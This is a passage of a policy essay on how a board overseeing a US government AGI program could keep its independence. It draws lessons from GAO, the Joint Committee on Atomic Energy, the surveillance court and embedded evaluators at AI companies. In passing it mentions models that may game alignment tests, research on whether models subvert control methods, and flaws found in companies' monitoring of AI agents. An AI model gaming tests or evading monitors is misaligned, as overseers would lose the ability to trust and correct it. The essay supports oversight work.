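The administration rejects these findings, arguing that GAO has no authority over the executive branch because it belongs to the legislative branch (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has called GAO "hyper partisan." GAO's record does not support that charge well. Brookings lists GAO rulings against the Obama administration and in favor of the first Trump administration. Taxpayers for Common Sense noted that GAO has also cleared the second Trump administration in at least one case, about a pause in water-recycling grants.

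The larger problem is enforcement. On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, President Trump proposed cancelling more than $800 million in spending. The House was out of session until after the November election, so Congress had almost no chance to act before the money expired, according to Freking's *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (2026). GAO found in its September 29 review, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), that the president could not withhold the money past its expiry date. The year before, Trump had used the same tactic on $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The Supreme Court let that cancellation stand without deciding whether it was legal, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026).

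According to Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*, the 1974 act lets the comptroller general sue to release impounded money, and the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling suggested that perhaps nobody else can. But GAO had not sued by mid-November 2026, although members of both parties had urged it to. A GAO spokesperson told MeriTalk that a lawsuit was a "last resort." The act also requires 25 days' notice to Congress before a lawsuit, counted only while Congress is in session, which is too slow to stop a cancellation announced five days before the money expires.

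### A vacancy at the top

Comptroller General Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. Orice Brown is now acting comptroller general, according to GAO. An acting head has less standing than a confirmed one to fight the White House, which may partly explain GAO's caution.

Congress has tried to keep presidents from choosing the comptroller general alone. Under a 1980 law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates, although the president does not have to pick one of them. The previous search took more than a year. In November 2026, after Republicans lost control of the next Congress, members had 24 hours to suggest names (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*). On November 16 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy at the White House budget office. GAO had repeatedly found that the office withheld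 money illegally.

Ueland has relevant experience, including four years as Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee. He told senators that he was not "a plant" and had barely discussed the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant’*). But in 2025 he told the Senate in writing that he supported Trump's position on "restoring impoundment authority." Goldsmith finds it hard to imagine Ueland suing over impoundments, and points out that a comptroller general also decides which investigations get staff and money.

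Ueland's nomination may fail. A Senate committee approved it by eight votes to seven on December 1, but Republican leaders left it out of a package of nominees they hope to confirm by the end of the year (Anderson, 2026, *GAO Watchdog*). Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, had refused to let the Senate vote on Ueland as part of a group (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). Ueland would therefore need a separate vote before Democrats take over the Senate in January.

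The harder an official is to remove, the more a president gains by choosing the right person. A later president could dismiss a loyalist from PCLOB on the first day in office, but Ueland could stay at GAO until 2041.

### *Bowsher v. Synar*: what GAO may not do

The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that GAO cannot carry out the law. The case concerned a 1985 act that set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed the limit, the comptroller general had to work out how much to cut from each program, and the president had to order exactly those cuts.

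The Court struck down this procedure by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that deciding on the cuts was part of carrying out the law, which is the executive branch's task. Because Congress could remove the comptroller general, it would keep control over that work. Congress had never used this power, but that made no difference, because officials have a reason to please whoever can remove them.

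Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Bowsher v. Synar*, thought it unrealistic to see the comptroller general as subservient to Congress. Congress could remove the comptroller general only for specified causes, after a hearing and by a procedure equivalent to passing a law. If Congress wanted a lackey, he wrote, "it did a remarkably poor job." He would have kept the deficit procedure and, if necessary, refused to let Congress use its removal power, as both houses had asked the Court to do.

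Blackmun was probably right about how comptrollers general behave, since they have a long record of independence from both branches. But his solution would no longer work, because it relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Slaughter*. Under *Bowsher*, Congress may not keep the power to remove someone who carries out the law, and under *Slaughter* the president generally must have it. Congress therefore cannot give GAO, or a similar body for an AGI program, authority to license a model or halt a training run.

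*Bowsher* may also threaten GAO's power to sue over impoundments. The government could argue that suing to enforce the law is an executive task, which an official Congress can remove may not perform. GAO could reply that it would be defending Congress's power over spending, and that *Slaughter* allows agencies that assist Congress. No court has settled the question. GAO has sued under the act only once, in 1975, and the Ford administration released the money before a court ruled.

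One possible reform would let Congress itself choose the comptroller general. Lawmakers began discussing such changes for legislative agencies after Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, in May 2025. In March 2026 a House committee cancelled a vote on a bill about the librarian to look for a bipartisan version, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Weigh Changing GAO, Librarian of Congress Appointments* (2026). Hayden's dismissal shows that working for Congress gives an official little protection without a rule on removal. But as Blackmun noted, an official whom Congress appoints may not exercise significant authority under federal law. A comptroller general chosen by Congress would be more loyal to it, but might lose the power to sue, which no other auditor has.

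### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once oversaw a secret technology program much more closely than GAO could. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons production and most nuclear research under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party.

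The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" of its activities. It had to report its plans and problems to the committee without being asked, whereas the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board needs to know what to ask for. In 1954 Congress extended the reporting duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work. It later used the same phrase in the law on reporting to its intelligence committees.

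The committee also had the expertise to understand what it learned and the power to act on it. Its permanent staff had security clearances and technical knowledge, and many of its members served for a decade or more. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both houses, so a single group of legislators wrote most of the country's nuclear law. By the mid-1960s, the commission needed the committee's authorization for its whole budget each year.

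A dispute in 1956 shows what the powers of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could achieve. A group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's own safety advisers reported that they did not know enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there, but the commission approved construction. It offered to give the committee the advisers' report only if the committee kept it confidential, and the chairman, Clinton Anderson, refused. In 1957 Congress made the safety advisers a permanent body, ordered them to publish their reports on reactor applications, and required public hearings on licenses.

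But the committee also enthusiastically promoted nuclear technology. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Brien McMahon, then the committee's chairman, and his staff director, William Borden, lobbied President Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. The committee later pressed the commission to build civilian reactors faster. The 1957 law that strengthened safety reviews also limited how much the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident.

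Several prominent members had a local stake in the program. Anderson represented New Mexico, home of Los Alamos, and Henry Jackson represented Washington State, where the Hanford site made plutonium. Albert Gore Sr. and Howard Baker came from Tennessee, which had the Oak Ridge laboratory. Legislators who did not care about nuclear energy had little reason to join. Secrecy made the problem worse, because other legislators could not easily check what the committee told them.

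By the early 1970s, critics argued that the committee had become an advocate for the program. Scientists outside the government, and some inside it, doubted that emergency cooling systems would prevent a reactor from melting down, but the committee's leaders mostly defended the industry. The criticism is fair, though the committee's enthusiasm may also have helped it get information, since officials tend to speak more freely to people who want them to succeed.

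The joint committee lost its position in stages. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and split those tasks between two agencies. Congress then no longer wanted one committee to do both jobs either. Several of the committee's most powerful members retired around that time, and other committees wanted a share of energy policy. In January 1977 the House took away the joint committee's power over bills, and Congress abolished the committee later that year.

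### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the only one of the three that can directly order the government to stop doing something. Congress created it in 1978, after investigations revealed that intelligence agencies had been spying on Americans for political reasons. The Chief Justice selects 11 federal district judges to serve on it for up to seven years. They keep their ordinary judgeships for life, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment.

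The government needs the court's approval before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. Under Section 702 the court instead reviews the program's rules, usually once a year. If the rules are deficient, it can order the government to correct them within 30 days or stop the part of the program they cover.

The court has used its powers against a major secret program. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking new phone records every day against a list of almost 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the court's required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton, who later ruled for LeBlanc and Felten, found that the NSA had "frequently and systemically violated" the court's rules. For several months he required the agency to get approval for each search, except in emergencies.

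The same case shows the court's main weakness. The violations had gone on for more than two years, and the court found out only because the government told it. The court's rules require the government to report its own mistakes, but the court has no investigators to find mistakes the government doesn't report. In 2013 Walton said publicly that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government provided.

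Most proceedings also have only one side. The target of a wiretap cannot know about it, so nobody challenges the government's account. The most damaging example from 2014 to 2019, the period later reviews covered, was the surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The court approved four applications, and in December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The judges had not noticed because the missing facts were in the FBI's files. Since 2015 the court has been able to call on outside lawyers with clearances when a case raises a new or important legal question. They can argue against the government's reading of the law, but they too depend mostly on the government for facts.

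Walton reported that during three months of 2013, about a quarter of the applications to the court changed substantially in response to its questions. Critics who call the court a rubber stamp because it rejects so few applications are therefore too harsh. But a judge can question only what is in an application, and the government runs some programs without submitting one. Most surveillance abroad under Executive Order 12333, for example, does not need the court's approval.

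### What each body gives up

| | GAO | Joint Committee | Surveillance court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of tenure | One 15-year term; only Congress can remove the head | Members stayed as long as voters and party leaders kept them | Judgeship for life, but at most seven years on this court |
| Access | Broad rights to records, but weak ones in intelligence | Agencies had to report without being asked | The government's filings and its answers to questions |
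| Expertise | Large staff of auditors and specialists | Technical staff and long-serving members | Generalist judges, a small legal staff and some outside advisers |
| Power to stop an activity | None, though it may sue to release withheld money | Only through laws and budgets that both houses passed | Can refuse approval or order changes, within the limits of the statute |
| Main weakness | A loyalist could hold the top post for 15 years | Members wanted the program to grow | The government controls the facts |

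The Joint Committee had by far the best access to information, but it lacked detachment. A modern version could have the same right to be kept informed, but it would have less power to block a program on its own. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can make binding decisions only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president. A committee may still require advance notice of a decision and recommend cutting off money, but it cannot veto the decision.

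The president cannot dismiss the surveillance court's judges, and they have the power to stop an activity, but they have little independent knowledge of it. The court therefore benefits greatly from overseers inside the executive branch. In the Page case, the inspector general found the errors, and the court then ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent more. PCLOB's reports could help the court in a similar way, but the administration can dismiss the people who write them.

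None of the three is safe from a Congress that sides with the president. In 2025 Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut GAO's budget by about half, although Congress did not adopt the cut. The party that controls Congress, which may also be the president's party, normally holds the majority on a joint committee. The judges are more secure, but they can review only what Congress assigns to them. When the remaining Section 702 orders expire in March 2027, the court will lose its yearly review of that program unless Congress restores the law.

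## What independence an AGI program's board could keep

No board exists to oversee a US government AGI program. Several people and organizations have proposed such a program since late 2024, but few have worked out who would oversee it.

### Proposals for a program and its overseers

The best-known proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI. Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategies. eWeek reported that it wanted Congress to authorize the executive branch to sign multi-year contracts, and that it wanted AI projects to get a high priority rating for defense supplies.

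The commission barely explained how the project would work, as Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, complained at the time. Commissioners indicated to Axios (2025) that they had left some details to the executive branch. One of them, Kuiken, acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way" but preferred that the US government have AGI rather than China's. If the executive branch also designed the oversight, the board might exist only by executive order, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did.

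Much of the debate since then has been about whether the government should run AI development at all. An article on the law and security site Lawfare argued that the broader Apollo program would be a better model than the Manhattan Project. The journalist Ackerman (2026) called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued the opposite. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions who would lead a national project and whether there would be one project or several.

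*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for oversight, though it takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development. Under this plan, Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with the legal authority to approve or reject the project's main decisions. Each new model would have to pass several checkpoints, which could come before and after the main training run, before the project's staff start using the model, and whenever the model gets access to more data, systems or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

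Hastings-Woodhouse published this plan nine months before the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Because the board would approve training runs, the president could now almost certainly dismiss its members at will. The supermajority rule would still give some protection, depending on how Congress worded it. Suppose a five-seat board needs four votes to approve a run, and two members object. If the president dismisses both, only three members remain, and the run has to wait until the Senate confirms at least one replacement. But if the law requires only four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can approve the run immediately.

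Other proposals would use Congress or private evaluators. In late 2026, the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* called for a committee of both chambers to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. AI companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Both respond to private AI development, but either could be adapted to a government program.

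### Why the job would be harder

Secrecy would probably hinder an AGI program's board more than it has hindered PCLOB or DNFSB. Surveillance under Section 702 rests on a public statute, and the nuclear sites DNFSB oversees have neighbors who care about accidents. An AGI program might have few outsiders who know enough to complain. If it relied on private developers, it would have commercial secrets as well as government ones.

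The program's own staff would then be the most likely source of warnings, and the law protects them poorly. Federal contractors have whistleblower protection when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

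Members would also be hard to find because they would need to understand how developers train the most advanced models, qualify for a clearance and have no stake in the program. Many people with that technical knowledge work for the developers or hold shares in them. DNFSB members cannot have significant financial ties to the Energy Department or its contractors, and a similar rule for an AGI board could exclude many of the best candidates. Looser ties are a problem too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff had to meet the legal independence standard for auditors.

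The members would have no settled standard to apply, either. A nuclear regulator can ask whether a reactor design would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. A board with excellent access could therefore still reach a conclusion that reasonable experts dispute, and a president could more easily dismiss its warnings as alarmist.

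Competition with China would give the president a motive to weaken the board. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a single government project could end the race among American companies and hold everyone to the same safety thresholds. But the usual argument for such a project is that the United States must build AGI before China does, so a board that recommended a delay would be questioning the program's purpose.

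The last difficulty is the speed of AI progress. METR measures this progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Each of DNFSB's last two appointments took two years. At the rate METR reported, task length would double about 6.7 times during a two-year vacancy, growing to about 100 times what it was at the start.

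| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between half-yearly reports to Congress | 6 | 1.7 | 3 times |
| DNFSB's period without a quorum in 2023–2024 | 9 | 2.5 | 6 times |
| From PCLOB's dismissals to the appeal hearing | 22 | 6.1 | 70 times |
| A two-year vacancy | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |

According to METR, public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would bring that to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

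The trend may not hold. If each doubling took twice as long, the two-year factor would be about 10 instead of 100. The figure also measures only the length of tasks, so a 100-fold increase does not make a model 100 times as dangerous. The risk also depends on the model's goals, its safeguards and the systems it can reach. But even the slower rate would cause trouble for a board without a quorum. PCLOB's reports on Section 702 came out nine years apart and described recognizably the same program. An AGI board that regained its quorum after two years would probably find that the program no longer used the models the board had been reviewing.

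### Independence by contract

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised lasting, "employee-like access" to the company for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI developer. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. The two companies' first agreements show how much independence a reviewer can get from a contract alone.

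Anthropic began with METR, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools. Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto its reports. The company's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

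METR published its first findings under broad access on November 5, including its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But unlike the company, it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous progress in automated research.

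Readers could see this disagreement but not most of the evidence behind METR's wider assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This concern is legitimate because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on redacted information, so readers at least knew that evidence was missing.

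OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for an agreed assessment. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six to find out whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI is not allowed to demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

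Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of its six-week project in the most detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and it can appeal disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. This disclosure is better than PCLOB's arrangement, under which the public may not learn of an agency's refusal.

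However, Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A government AGI program might never release its most capable models, in which case the same restriction would stop evaluators from publishing anything about them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to four agreed questions | A handful of models and selected tests |
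| What the company can keep out of reports | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information; employees' unconfirmed statements | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| Evaluator may disclose that limits affected its findings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that they did not have employee-level access. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its project. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a warning from researchers at Nightingale that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

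Gyges had gone further in September, before METR's team moved in, and argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it had too few staff, was too close to the company and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The first two complaints seem partly fair. But METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should not need Anthropic's money. Its small teams also did useful work in three-week tests earlier in 2026, finding new vulnerabilities in what METR describes as Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring of their AI agents.

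The complaint about authority is correct, because a company that ended its agreement would suffer bad publicity but would not violate a statute. The company could also try to buy the evaluator. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The government can't buy DNFSB, but it can offer jobs to the board's members.

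### Four designs

Congress could choose an advisory board like PCLOB, a commission that licenses training runs, a body within Congress, or evaluators who work under contract. The table rates how well each would resist the five ways of weakening a board. The advisory board is rated as if it had a written clause allowing members to be removed only for cause, which PCLOB lacks, and the body within Congress as if it were a joint committee with its own technical staff. The ratings are inferences from how existing bodies have fared, because nobody has tried any of these designs on an AGI program.

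| Threat | Advisory board | Licensing commission | Joint committee of Congress | Contracted evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members dismissed | Medium: the clause would probably stand, but a lawsuit takes years | Weak: the president can dismiss members at will | Strong: the president has no say | Weak: the program can end the contract |
| Seats left empty | Weak, unless members stay until replaced | Medium: the program needs a quorum to get its licenses | Strong: each chamber fills its own seats | Medium: evaluators hire their own staff, but the program can reject them |
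| Money withheld | Weak: the White House budget office releases it | Weak: the same applies to license fees | Medium: the White House cannot hold it back, but a hostile majority can cut it | Medium: private donors can pay |
| Information refused | Medium: broad rights but no quick way to enforce them | Strong: no information, no license | Medium: the committee can press for budget cuts, but only Congress can make them | Weak: the contract sets the limits |
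| Only one side left | Weak: three members of one party form a quorum | Weak: the president can dismiss everyone else | Weak: the majority may belong to the president's party | Medium: several groups can publish separately |

The licensing commission looks strongest in its access to information and weakest in its members' protection from dismissal. President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before *Slaughter* had settled whether presidents could do so. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that the commission now faces pressure to approve new reactors quickly and has lost much of its ability to resist it.

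The essay describes other safeguards that might make up for some of the loss. Opponents of an unsafe reactor license can sue, and judges can make the commission follow its statute. Nuclear operators must carry private insurance, so an insurer can charge more to a company that neglects safety. Both safeguards would probably be weaker for a government AGI program, so they would compensate less if its commission lost its independence. Few outsiders would know enough about a secret training run to challenge it in court, and the federal government usually bears its own losses instead of buying insurance.

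The president cannot remove members of a joint congressional committee, but the committee cannot halt a training run by itself. Such a committee can also easily come to champion the program it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Pressure to build AGI first would push an AGI committee the same way.

Contracted evaluators have technical skill that the other bodies would struggle to hire. In a classified program, though, the government would decide which evaluators got clearances and what they could publish. They would work better under contract to the board than to the program, because the program could not end the contract on its own and their access would come from the board's statutory rights.

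The advisory board has no strong ratings, but it is the only one of the four with both a statutory right to see the program's records and a reasonable chance of keeping its members. It is also the easiest to strengthen, because most of its weaknesses come from how Congress wrote the PCLOB and DNFSB statutes.

### Clauses that would help

The simplest improvement would be to let members stay after their terms end until someone replaces them, regardless of how many other members are in office. DNFSB had this rule until 2020. A seat would then become empty only if its holder resigned, died or was dismissed.

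A drawback of the rule is that a president who likes the current members has no reason to nominate anyone else, so some could stay for many years and grow close to the program. The statute should also state that protection from dismissal continues after the term ends. Otherwise the government could argue that the protection expired with the term, and a member waiting for a replacement would be the easiest to remove.

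Automatic reports to Congress would be worth having, but the half-yearly schedule of PCLOB and DNFSB is too slow. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports within the project on regular dates, after a set increase in effective compute, and whenever a capability on an agreed list appears. Effective compute is the computation that goes into a model, adjusted for better algorithms. In 2025, AI companies already used increases in effective compute to trigger new tests. OpenAI's threshold was a doubling, Anthropic's a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one.

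In that plan, the reports go to the board, designated officials in the executive branch, and the project's auditors and risk monitors. Congress could require the program to send the same reports to its committees at the same time. Because the program itself would have to send them, the committees would keep receiving reports when the board had no quorum. The plan models its urgent warnings on CRITIC, a government system that sends the president intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel could include the leaders of the relevant committees.

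Reports have little effect unless someone acts on them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that legislators could use AI tools to review long agency records, which would make frequent technical reports easier to handle. But it concedes that "none of this substitutes for congressional will." Automatic reports would at least prevent members of Congress from claiming later that they had not known.

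Multi-year funding helps the board mainly if the money is released automatically, since the White House budget office could otherwise withhold it. The U.S.-China commission wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multi-year contracts for AGI development. If Congress agreed but funded the board one year at a time, a budget dispute could leave the board without staff while the program continued. The board's funding should therefore last as long as the program's contracts, and a law that extends the contracts should extend the funding too.

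The clause providing for resident inspectors may be the most valuable of the four. DNFSB's inspectors stayed at the weapons sites when much of the federal workforce went home in 2025, and the board had its worst access problems in Nevada, where it has no resident inspectors. In an AGI program, inspectors could sit with the teams that train models and watch the monitoring systems directly. Officials who wanted to stall them would have to do so in person, and the inspectors would know which documents to ask for.

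Toyota lets any worker on a production line halt it over a safety concern, and Hastings-Woodhouse would give technical staff a similar power, with longer pauses needing more senior approval. Letting the board's inspectors stop a training run would be legally risky, because ordering a halt looks like executive power and the board might lose its protection from dismissal as a result. Congress could instead let an inspector request a pause from a designated program official, who would have an hour to stop the run or refuse in writing. Someone the president can dismiss would still make the decision, and any refusal would go to Congress automatically.

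Inspectors can also become too friendly with the people they work beside every day, or hope to be hired by them. Rotating inspectors would help, as would a cooling-off period before they could take a job with the program or its contractors. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

### No quorum, no next training run

All four clauses make a board harder to weaken, but none penalizes the president for leaving it without a quorum. Congress could add a clause that does. If the board lacked a quorum for more than, say, 90 days, the program could not spend money on a new training run above a certain size until the quorum was restored.

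The lapse rule would reverse the usual incentive. When PCLOB lost its quorum, surveillance continued and the president lost nothing. Under the rule, a president who wanted the next model would need a working board to get it. The rule would probably work best against neglect, since an administration in a hurry for the model would not forget to nominate members.

The rule also has a legal advantage over licensing. The board would still only review and report, with no vote on whether a run goes ahead. Congress would be using its own spending power, which normally lets it attach conditions. The government might still argue that the rule pressures the president into keeping officers he wants to dismiss, and no court has ruled on a clause quite like this one. If private developers trained the models with their own money, a spending ban would not bind them, and Congress would have to make the legal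 authority for the run lapse instead.

A 90-day grace period seems about right. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days and about 3 in 180 days. With a much shorter period, a single resignation could disrupt the program before anyone could reasonably replace the member.

The most serious objection is that a president could fill the seats with loyalists, since the rule depends on the number of members and not on their independence. On a five-member board, a president could dismiss the critics, seat three allies and start the next run with those allies in control of the board's reports. The Senate would still have to confirm the nominees, which would give the public some chance to learn who they are, but a Senate led by the president's party would probably approve them.

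Any change that makes loyalists less of a danger gives opponents more power to block the program. For example, if Congress required the quorum to include a member recommended by the other party's leaders, that member could stop the program by resigning, and the leaders could keep it stopped by not recommending a replacement.

The second objection is that Congress could waive the rule whenever it became inconvenient, because one Congress cannot bind the next. It might well do so if China seemed close to overtaking the United States. In 2026 Congress passed two short extensions of Section 702 when it could not agree on a longer one, and it could pass repeated short waivers here in the same way. Even so, legislators would have to vote to let the program run without oversight, whereas under the present system a vacancy continues by default and nobody has to answer for it. To keep that advantage,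 Congress would have to pass any waiver openly, not in a classified part of a defense bill.

Opponents could also use the rule to halt the program. A majority of senators could refuse to confirm anyone, and if only three members were in office, any one of them could break the quorum by leaving. The decision to stop a national program should not depend on one person's resignation, even if people who think AGI development is too dangerous might see that as a benefit. Congress would have good reason to waive a rule that let one member do this.

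Either of two changes would reduce the problem. The Senate could confirm several alternates in advance, from both parties, who would step in when a seat came open. This would also shorten vacancies from years to days, though the president could try to dismiss the alternates too. Alternatively, the lapse could apply only if the president had nominated nobody within the 90 days, so that Senate delay would not trigger it. A president could get around this by nominating people who had no chance of confirmation. But the rule would have covered DNFSB in 2025, when nine months after the board lost its quorum, President Trump had still nominated nobody.

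If the main danger is a president who neglects the board, the version based on nominations is enough and carries little risk of obstruction. If the president wants the board to fail, only the stricter version would help much, and even then the president could appoint loyalists. For a program with stakes this high, the stricter version with alternates seems better, because it makes obstruction harder without excusing a president who leaves the seats empty.

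Congress would also have to define a training run carefully. After Section 702 expired in June 2026, surveillance continued under existing court orders. An AGI program could similarly keep extending an old run instead of starting a new one, so the limit should apply to the total computation that goes into a model. The rule would not cover models the program had already trained, either. Some of the greatest risks could arise when staff give such a model access to more systems or use it to speed up their own research. Congress could apply the same condition to those steps, but this would give the program's opponents more ways to stop it.
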